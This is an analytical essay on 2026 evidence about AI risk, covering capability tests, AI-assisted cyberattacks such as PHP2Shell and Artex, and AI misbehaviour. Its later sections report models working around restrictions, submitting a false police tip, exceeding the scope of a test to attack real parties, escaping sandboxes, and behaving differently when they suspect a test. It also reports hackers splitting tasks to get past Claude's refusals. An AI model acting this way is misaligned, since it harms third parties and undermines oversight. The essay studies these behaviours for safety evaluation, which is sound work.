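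One alternative is to ask people. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is a reason for caution, because METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down at around that time. Value and speed are different measures, so both results could be right. But METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey.

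Overall, METR's evidence suggests that the 2025 slowdown no longer applies to AI coding tools. The result was fair for early-2025 tools used by experts who knew their own code very well. A trial of one- to two-hour tasks, with a person in charge throughout, also gives little information about a model that can work on its own for 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra typically did on Zero Energy.

METR randomised tasks, so it could compare each developer with themselves. This gives fairly precise results from a few developers, but they may be unusual. Active Site randomised people, because someone who has learned a technique with AI can't unlearn it for a second attempt without AI. This required ten times as many participants and still produced only nine successes. AISI's ranges involve no people, so their results don't measure uplift. A model might break into a network alone and still be of little use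 to a novice who gives it bad instructions, or it might fail alone and be very useful to an expert who helps it past one obstacle.

### When a test misses ability or stops measuring it

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, which includes writing good instructions, providing tools and paying for enough computing power. If elicitation is weak, a test understates what the model can do.

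AISI limited each attempt at The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. In April the model couldn't complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure provided almost no evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that a later version of the model finished both ranges. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might likewise have beaten Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

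Elicitation may also have affected the laboratory trial, where 40% of the group with AI never gave a model a picture of their work. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use would not obviously have changed the outcome.

Because of weak elicitation, a failure usually deserves less weight than a success. Suppose poor instructions mean that a capable model passes a test only 40% of the time, while an incapable one never passes. If the model is initially 50% likely to be capable, a single success raises that probability to 100%, but a single failure lowers it only to 37.5%. Better instructions may not help if a model notices that it is being tested and holds back.

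A test can also become too easy to be useful, which researchers call saturation. Once several models finish a range every time, the score no longer shows which is best or how far their abilities exceed the test. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI built Zero Energy to last much longer, but two models saturated it the first time AISI used it. The laboratory trial had the opposite problem, because so few people in either group finished that the main measure could hardly distinguish between the groups.

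Testers replace a test once models can pass it, so as long as models keep improving, there will be regular headlines about AI beating the hardest test yet. People outside the field can learn more from how soon a test is beaten than from the fact that it was beaten. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", and AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber ability this year. People who relied on slower forecasts therefore have reason to raise their estimate of large-scale cyber damage.

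### Why hacking and biology can give different results

A model that attacks a network can do the whole job itself. The work consists of reading and writing text, which models do well, and the model learns within seconds whether a command worked. It can easily make hundreds of attempts, and a single success may be enough. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the model's suggestions by hand. The cells may take days to show that something went wrong, and the person may not know which step caused the problem. So tests that find models excellent at attacking networks and tests that find them of limited help in a laboratory can both be correct.

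The tests also measure different things. AISI gave a model a goal and let it work without human help, whereas Active Site tested what novices could do with a model. A biology test closer to Zero Energy would let a model direct laboratory robots, and a cyber test closer to Active Site's would measure how many more novices could break into a network with AI than without it. The trials and ranges described here did neither.

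Someone who fears an engineered disease more because GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy therefore needs a further argument. The most plausible one is that the general improvement behind the models' hacking ability may also have made them better at planning experiments and finding mistakes. A trial with the models of late 2026 could measure how much a novice would benefit from this in practice.

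## Attacks, near misses and absent disasters in the real world

If AI is making large-scale cyber damage much more likely, some effects should already be visible outside test networks. Attackers should be using AI and breaking into more organisations in less time, and some should be exploiting flaws before a fix reaches their victims. Eventually, an attack should shut down power, payments or hospitals for longer than people can manage without them.

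By early December 2026, attackers were using AI on a large scale, and a few had exploited flaws that had no fix yet. No AI-enabled attack had stopped an essential service for long enough to count as a catastrophe.

### Attacks that investigators have tied to AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to run an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a handful of decisions per campaign. The hackers got around Claude's refusals by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

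Anthropic had good grounds for saying that AI did the work, because it runs the model and could read the sessions. Outsiders found the claim about China harder to judge, because Anthropic published no technical traces that they could compare with their own records.

In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. In November, it reported that an AI system had used a published fix to develop an attack and had carried it through to actual use. Epoch AI's researchers had done the same with Firefox as an experiment. Investigators who don't run the model can't read the attackers' sessions with it, so they have to infer AI's part from the code and tools left behind, which is more error-prone than reading the sessions.

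By the autumn, attackers no longer had to build such systems themselves. That summer, a Chinese engineer had released Artex, a tool for defenders that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Hackers adapted it, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). Artex relies entirely on outside AI models. It typically attacks a target with many exploits for known flaws that the target hasn't fixed. The engineer took the code down in October, but copies still circulate.

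On 1 December, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving Artex and similar tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Canadian officials described attacks in which the attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. Firms that help victims recover told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, though this figure doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

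US officials also think hackers tied to China probably used Artex against the FBI's crime database, the Agriculture Department and a system used by the CIA. According to Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform*, the CIA system was an unclassified platform for analysing public information, and the Chinese Embassy rejects the allegations. Nobody has said publicly how serious these breaches were.

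CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that AI hacking tools let attackers work faster and reach more organisations, but don't change the techniques they use or the flaws they target. Otto's *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) reports that alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany describe the same pattern.

The autumn's attacks mostly did not depend on finding unknown flaws, the ability that caused the alarm in April. Many victims could have protected themselves by installing existing fixes, which is reassuring for organisations that update quickly but much less so for those that take years. At least one case may be an exception. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers breaking into universities in Asia had apparently used Cairn, a tool similar to Artex, to find an unknown flaw (a zero-day).

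Attackers who move this fast give up stealth and depth, Joe Lin told the news site Nextgov/FCW. Lin runs Twenty, an American company that makes tools for offensive hacking. The loss of stealth makes attackers easier to catch if somebody is watching for them.

### PHP2Shell, a flaw that nobody thought usable

The closest thing to a large-scale cyber disaster in 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that web servers use to build the pages they send to visitors. According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP. Headlines misreported this as 70% of the internet. The figure also doesn't measure how many sites an attacker could have taken over.

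Security firms gave the name PHP2Shell to two related flaws in PHP. The first involved the limit PHP sets on how much memory each request can use. If a request reached that limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. On one common type of server, a stranger could use this to run their own code without a password. In the second flaw, an error at the wrong point left PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

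A PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory-limit flaw in 2024 while fixing something else, as the PHP Foundation recounts in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The team suspected that an attack might be possible, but nobody could find a way to carry one out. Every fix they considered would break existing programs, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or require changes to many add-ons written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a structural failure.

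In 2026, the foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos, but it says its alarm began with a later audit. Calif, a security firm, began that audit on 30 July as part of an OpenAI programme. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a working attack that needed no special conditions. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and on 24 August the security firm Wiz reported further ways to exploit it. Calif and Wiz both said AI systems had helped them, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026).

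With the memory-limit flaw, AI therefore helped mainly at the second of the six steps from a flaw to a catastrophe, which is making the flaw usable. People had already noticed the problem and set it aside, partly because they knew of no way to exploit it. Many old flaws have been left alone for the same reason, but maintainers can no longer assume that a flaw is safe to leave because there is no known way to exploit it. Three teams also found the same problem within two weeks, which suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found it too.

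The foundation gave the fix to software distributors in advance and planned to publish it on 22 October. Secrecy broke down on 20 October. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online and that Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Copies of the video spread after Calif deleted it. The foundation says the software firm Chainguard released files containing the fix early on 21 October, before the agreed time, which allowed anyone to study it. The foundation published the fix that day.

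Agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took websites offline as a precaution, and the FBI, the National Security Agency and the prime minister of Japan urged people to update (Forlini, 2026, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*). Greig puts the number of sites taken down in the hundreds, while Scribner says dozens. Many of the people who ran servers were unprepared. They spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had it (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*).

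### The mass attack that did not come

Somebody outside the group of researchers and distributors knew about the flaws before they were fixed. One of Amazon's honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers and record what they do, recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fix. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks the attacker had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be right, since researchers reported them in August and the first recorded attempt came in October, but there may have been earlier attempts that nobody recorded.

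Once the fix was out, attempted attacks rose from thousands to tens of thousands within minutes and soon reached the millions, according to Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln. Very few are known to have worked. In SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, published on 26 October, Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr answered with a firm "No" when asked whether attackers could now break into PHP servers reliably and indiscriminately. Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in.

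Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, another security firm, warned against confusing three things: a large number of attempts, a working attack on one server, and a mass attack that succeeds against many kinds of server. There had clearly been many attempts, and there was also good evidence of working attacks on individual servers. Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on honeypots he had deliberately made easy to attack.

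*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successes by 29 October. Another firm, Dream, used an attacker's own tools and logs to reconstruct a much more careful campaign. The attacker began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls (devices that filter traffic entering a network) and narrowed it to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Dream found 24 compromised firewalls. On 22 of them, the attacker only installed a hidden way back in. On the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, the attacker also obtained passwords, private keys and a map of the network.

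The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) calls this attack AI-assisted. Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This is decent evidence that AI helped, but it doesn't establish how much. Dream also cites the Chinese models as one reason to think the attacker was Chinese. That is weak evidence by itself because people everywhere use these models, but the attacker's language and other tools pointed the same way.

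### Exaggeration, defence or luck?

One possible reason there was no mass attack is that people exaggerated the danger. The flaws were hard to exploit, and dozens of experts said most attacks would have to be tailored to the target. Estimates of how many systems were exposed also varied widely. Palo Alto Networks counted 22.6 million potentially vulnerable instances, while VirusTotal, a security service owned by Google, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Neither had confirmed that the systems it counted could be attacked.

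Another explanation is that the defence worked. Whittaker, who admits expecting a wave of mass hacks, credits the months of coordination that got the fix to the biggest web hosts before the public announcement. But the security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the fix. If millions of servers stayed vulnerable and attackers still didn't take them over, the fix can't be the whole explanation, though it may be a large part of it, since the biggest hosts are also the most valuable targets.

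Whittaker also thinks defenders were lucky. The video leaked two days before the planned release, when the fix was nearly ready, but it could have leaked in August. The foundation examined several attack programs that circulated that night and found none that worked. The company Trail of Bits says it has since built one that takes full control of ordinary, busy servers, but it has not released the program. If so, the difficulty of building a working attack, which protected everyone in October, was temporary.

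Each explanation predicts something different about evidence that investigators could still collect.

| Explanation | Servers that never got the fix | Recorded attacks, replayed against copies of the servers before the fix | Trail of Bits' program, tested on ordinary servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger was exaggerated | Most stay safe for years | Most fail | Fails on most |
| The defence worked | Attackers take over many of them | Many succeed | Works on most |
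| Luck held | Most stay safe until someone releases a good attack program | Most fail | Works on most |

The evidence up to the end of October fits luck somewhat better than the other two explanations, mainly because so few attacks worked even though so many servers lacked the fix. That judgement depends heavily on Trail of Bits' description of its own program. The explanations are also compatible. The flaws were probably hard enough to use that attackers needed time, and defenders used that time well.

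A third serious PHP flaw became public on 23 October, and the PHP project was still preparing the fix on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Those four weeks test how much harm attackers do when there is no official fix. If they did little with the flaw, that would be evidence that the danger was exaggerated, at least for flaws of this kind. If they did a lot, it would suggest that the coordinated fix in October had prevented real harm.

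### How prevention destroys the proof that it was needed

If engineers fix a flaw in time, nothing happens, whether the flaw was dangerous or harmless. The absence of a disaster is therefore almost no evidence about whether the flaw was dangerous. This is often called the prevention paradox. People can see the disruption prevention caused, including the websites that went offline and the engineers who worked through their weekends, but they can't see the disaster it prevented. People who took the last warning seriously may therefore be less willing to act on the next one.

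The absence of a disaster after a precaution neither vindicates nor refutes the warning, so people who warn can't use the paradox to claim every quiet month as a success. For example, Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview, and the months after April would have been free of a Mythos-driven disaster whether the restriction prevented one or there was none to prevent.

To judge whether a precaution prevented a disaster, we can look at places where nobody took it. Doctors compare treated patients with untreated ones, and a honeypot without the fix is like an untreated patient. Karimi's results show that some real attackers could break into an unprotected server. But he had made his machines unusually easy to attack, so we can't infer from them what would have happened to ordinary ones. A honeypot configured like a typical small company's website would be better evidence, and so would a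 survey of neglected servers a year later. Forecasts help too, if people write down beforehand how many break-ins they expect with the fix and without it.

### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI, because security workers were already calling the previous month's attacks "Black October". The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

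If people had counted that week as an AI attack, it would have seemed to strongly confirm the fear of large-scale cyber damage. People suspected an attack because of the timing and what they already expected, and both would have been the same if the failures had ordinary causes.

The director of national intelligence did, however, attribute the NSA's outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found, and hurried repairs can break things. An outage of this kind is a real harm from finding so many flaws at once, but it isn't evidence that attackers can shut down a country.

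Greig mentions the autumn's breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation and Justice alongside CISA's warning about AI tools, but doesn't say that the attackers used AI in each. Officials have connected Artex to the CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department cases, but they describe intrusions, not the lasting loss of a service that society depends on. Investigators can also easily mistake an attack run by AI for the work of a person, because tools like Artex use familiar techniques.

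### What followed the wider release

Within months of Mythos Preview's announcement, GPT-5.5 had matched the model on one simulated network, anyone could download GLM 5.3, and Artex had appeared. Breaches then rose sharply in the autumn. This sequence matched earlier warnings that wider access would lead to more attacks.

The sequence is weaker evidence about the cause. Artex mostly tries known exploits against targets that haven't updated, and a model far less able than Mythos Preview might manage that. The increase could have come from the new models, from software that made existing models easier to use in attacks, or from a few state-backed groups becoming more active. To tell these apart, investigators would need to know which models the attackers had connected to their tools, and whether attacks increased each time a stronger model came out. Dream found traces of DeepSeek, Kimi and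 Claude Code in the campaign it investigated, but one campaign can't show what caused the overall increase.

Attackers may also have gained unrestricted access to a model as good as Mythos Preview only very recently. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far downloadable models lag, a downloadable model that good would have appeared in October or November. Before then, attackers who wanted one had to get past a company's safeguards.

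### How much the absence of disaster should reassure

As with the warnings about arming Ukraine, how much the absence of disaster should reassure us depends on how large a danger people predicted. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 50% chance to each of two views. On the first, AI has created a 5% chance of large-scale cyber damage every month. On the second, the chance is 0.5% a month. Eight months without such damage had a 66% chance under the first view and a 96% chance under the second, so the probability of the first view should fall to about 41%. If the first view had put the danger at 30% a month, its probability would fall to about 6%. The quiet since April is therefore strong evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but weak evidence against a danger that builds up over years.

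Counting the eight months from April also favours the sceptic. If the danger comes mainly from unrestricted models as able as Mythos Preview, perhaps only one month should count. One month without a disaster lowers the probability of the 5% view from 50% to about 49%.

People who remain worried often reply that attacks may have happened without anybody noticing. O'Reilly points out that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later, after investigators have finished their work. This is a good reason not to conclude much from the small number of known PHP2Shell victims. But it is a poor explanation for the absence of a catastrophe, because even attackers who can hide inside a network can't hide a power cut that lasts for weeks.

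More worryingly, some attackers may already be able to do serious damage but be choosing not to. Spies usually want to keep their access, and criminals want victims who can pay. The attacker in Dream's investigation left a way back into 22 firewalls and did nothing else with them. If such restraint partly explains the absence of disasters, then that absence is evidence about what attackers currently want as well as what they can do, and a war could quickly change what they want.

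The absence of disaster is less informative about the other fears. Very few people have ever tried to kill large numbers of others with a disease, so even if AI had doubled their chance of success, a few years would most likely pass without such an attack. In most accounts, loss of control requires systems more capable than those of 2026, so the people who fear it didn't expect it by now. And people can only ever observe that humanity has survived, however high the risk of extinction was.

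## Evidence about what AI systems do when not told to cause harm

A perfect score on a hacking test can't show whether a model will use the skill against its owners, because an obedient model with the same skill would score just as well. Bengio and colleagues list capability as only one of three conditions for loss of control. The system must also tend to use its abilities against human control, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

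A good test of whether a model tends to cause harm would give it a harmless task and a chance to do harm along the way, without telling it to take that chance. Researchers would count how often the model took the chance, and they would need reason to think it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. None of the main results from 2026 meets all these conditions, but several meet some.

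### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action that its Claude models had taken during evaluations and internal use, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

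The tasks included web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. They had nothing to do with hacking, so the cases are better evidence of what a model tends to do than anything it does in a hacking test. In most cases, Claude couldn't finish the task within its limits and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "persistence".

"Most" here is a share of the cases that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often Claude meets a restriction and stops. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the safety document that Anthropic published with the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. But most responses probably involve no restriction that the model has a reason to circumvent, so the rate among those that do is probably higher. A rate just under 0.01% would still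 mean nearly 100 cases per million responses.

The case that drew the most attention involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it submitted a tip through a police form on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

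Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip, which went to spam and never reached an investigator. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They also stressed that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", a quote used in the headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic judges that all these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September. That seems right about the harm done, but the tip did no harm because it went to spam, which has no bearing on what the model tends to do. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but the gap in the instructions doesn't fully excuse them. A temporary worker with the same instructions would hardly have invented evidence in a murder case, and,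 as Anthropic points out, people give models vague tasks every day.

### When the task was already an attack

The more serious incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises, all built by one outside partner. In four of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models' cyber safeguards were off, as is normal in such tests.

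Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for more incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three but missed some relevant transcripts, and the fourth turned up in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other incident as severe.

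Most of the 481 million transcripts involved no attack for the model to carry out and no real system for it to reach. It is more useful to compare the four cases with the number of runs that had both, which must be far smaller. The search also relied on a Claude model to recognise misbehaviour by other Claude models.

In a July test, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get an uninvolved software maintainer to accept malicious code. UK AISI's *Investigating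 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

In all of these incidents, someone had told the model to attack something, but no one had told it to attack the people affected. The incidents are therefore evidence about how well a model stays within the limits of an assigned attack, and much weaker evidence about whether it would start one unprompted.

The models might also have acted differently if it had been clear that the targets were real. Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

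AISI's researchers built simulated versions of their own test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently wrote in its reasoning that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So its behaviour can't all be explained by a sincere belief that no real people were involved. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed it too.

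### Lower rates from models that suspect a test

In Anthropic's tests, its newer models went outside their sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 did. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

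However, Mythos 5.2 also voices suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. Suspicion here means only that the possibility of a test appears in the model's written reasoning or in researchers' readings of its internal activity.

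Rough arithmetic shows why this weakens the reassurance. Suppose the 96% figure also held in the sandbox, and Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test. It would then have broken the rules in about 78% of the other 4% of scenarios. The sandbox result is also consistent with suspicion making no difference, in which case the model's violation rate in ordinary use might be about 3%. A model with Mythos 5's tendencies that behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test would have scored about 1.6%, so on these assumptions, suspicion alone could explain the entire improvement.

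Another measure of test awareness supports a more favourable view of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found such an effect in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If awareness had prevented violations in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, a model with Mythos 5's tendencies would still have broken the rules in about 22% of them, so better training would have to explain most of the fall to 3.1%. But the audits used different scenarios from the sandbox, and cheema finds Anthropic's description of the 43% figure confusing.

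The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, including whether it makes the behaviour better or worse. A model may behave well because it suspects that it is being watched, or badly because it assumes that nobody real can get hurt, as Mythos 5 often assumed in its reasoning during the AISI investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

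Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Researchers could learn more by running the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test, and by comparing the results with monitoring of ordinary use.

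### The chimpanzee comparison

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe to use 132 signs of American Sign Language. Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, and by 1978 many researchers thought apes were close to mastering language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was a repetitive 16-sign request for an orange, and that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

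*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming" was repeating these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. The researchers worked at AISI and took the risk seriously, but thought the studies available in mid-2025 were too weak to show whether AI systems schemed.

One of their complaints is the reliance on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker online and deceived that worker by pretending to be blind. But a researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the browsing, which the model couldn't do.

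Another complaint is that the studies lack proper controls. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, as would any model that simply follows instructions. In other experiments, researchers gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down, and treated wavering between them as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless case, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, then the original result seems sinister mainly because of the story the researchers built around it.

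They also object to attributing beliefs and desires to models without enough evidence, as in the statement that models "understand that they are scheming". An actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show what the actor wants or how he will behave offstage.

Researchers who build such tests can reasonably reply that stress tests designed to find failures have less need of a control group, because a single case can refute the claim that a model always follows its rules. Anthropic presented its best-known example, in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, as a stress test rather than a sample of normal use. Summerfield and colleagues answer that one wrong line call doesn't show whether a tennis player is cheating or made a mistake. Both points hold, because one case can prove that a behaviour is possible but can't show how common it is or what causes it.

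The reply about language is also partly persuasive. It is hard to define deception without saying that the deceiver represents the truth in some way and conceals it. If a model is like an actor, users still spend nearly all their time with one character, the helpful assistant, so that character's tendencies matter even if nothing behind it has desires.

Some people would accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reject this, arguing that high stakes don't make a result more likely to be true.

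The 2026 investigations meet much of the criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the AISI incident under controlled conditions and compared models from several companies. Anthropic edited a transcript to test whether belief in a simulation explained the behaviour. The original incidents affected real people rather than fictional characters, and AISI's test has a known number of trials, so the behaviour's frequency can be calculated. Olli Järviniemi, the AISI study's lead author, had also co-written one of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticised. The main remaining weakness is that the worst behaviour still comes from tests that told the model to carry out an attack and switched off safeguards.

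### Error, eagerness or a stable aim

What these incidents imply for loss of control depends on why the models acted as they did. The simplest explanation is error. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to reach the location rather than the coin. The false tip in Philadelphia may have been a similar mistake, with the model treating a police form as another practice exercise.

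If the incidents were caused by errors, violations should serve no consistent purpose and should become rarer as models improve. The incidents would then give little more reason to fear losing control of AI and almost no more reason to fear extinction, although an agent connected to a power grid could still do serious damage by mistake.

Most of the evidence fits over-eager pursuit of a task better. Persistence despite a restriction looks like this, and so do the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September. In those incidents, the models never abandoned the assigned exercise for another goal, and they never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop. LeCun gave a similar explanation for the Hugging Face break-in.

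This explanation gives some support to the fear of losing control, because Hinton's argument requires only a system that treats an order to shut down as an obstacle to its task. However, a model that pursues only its current task has no reason to resist once the task is over, so people would have many chances to notice the problem and correct it. Over-eagerness could lead to extinction only if some task were easier without people and the system could defeat every attempt to stop it.

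A model with a stable aim against its users would be much more dangerous, because it would pursue that aim across unrelated tasks and would probably conceal it. The incidents on real websites and in the hacking exercises provide little sign of such an aim. In case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic does describe agents acting on motivations of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human co-worker. But Anthropic was looking for examples of failure, so the case studies can't show how common such behaviour is. A motive that appears in one scenario may also be absent in the next.

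Over-eagerness could develop into broader misbehaviour. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model trained on real coding tasks learned to cheat for high scores. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of this, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The model was experimental, but the result is a reason to treat cheating as more than a nuisance.

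A well-hidden aim is hard to rule out, because a model that had one would also do well in tests. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* says it is "very unlikely" that the company has missed severe misalignment that affects its models' behaviour generally. Misalignment is a tendency to act against what developers or users intend. The report combines four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and direct assessments of the current ones. Each line supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" by itself. Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. The report lists one possible limitation that could make more than one of the four wrong at once, which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

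Outside scrutiny of this judgement has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

If an AI system were confirmed to have a goal that works against its users, loss of control would be much more probable, because the system would have a lasting reason to resist correction. That alone would not make extinction likely. The goal could be to gain computing power or avoid being replaced, and killing people might not help with either.

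### Do these tendencies grow with ability?

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that there was too little evidence to determine reliably whether or how the capabilities and tendencies of current AI systems would scale into a risk of losing control. Some experts consider even extinction plausible. Others consider loss of control implausible because they expect either that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

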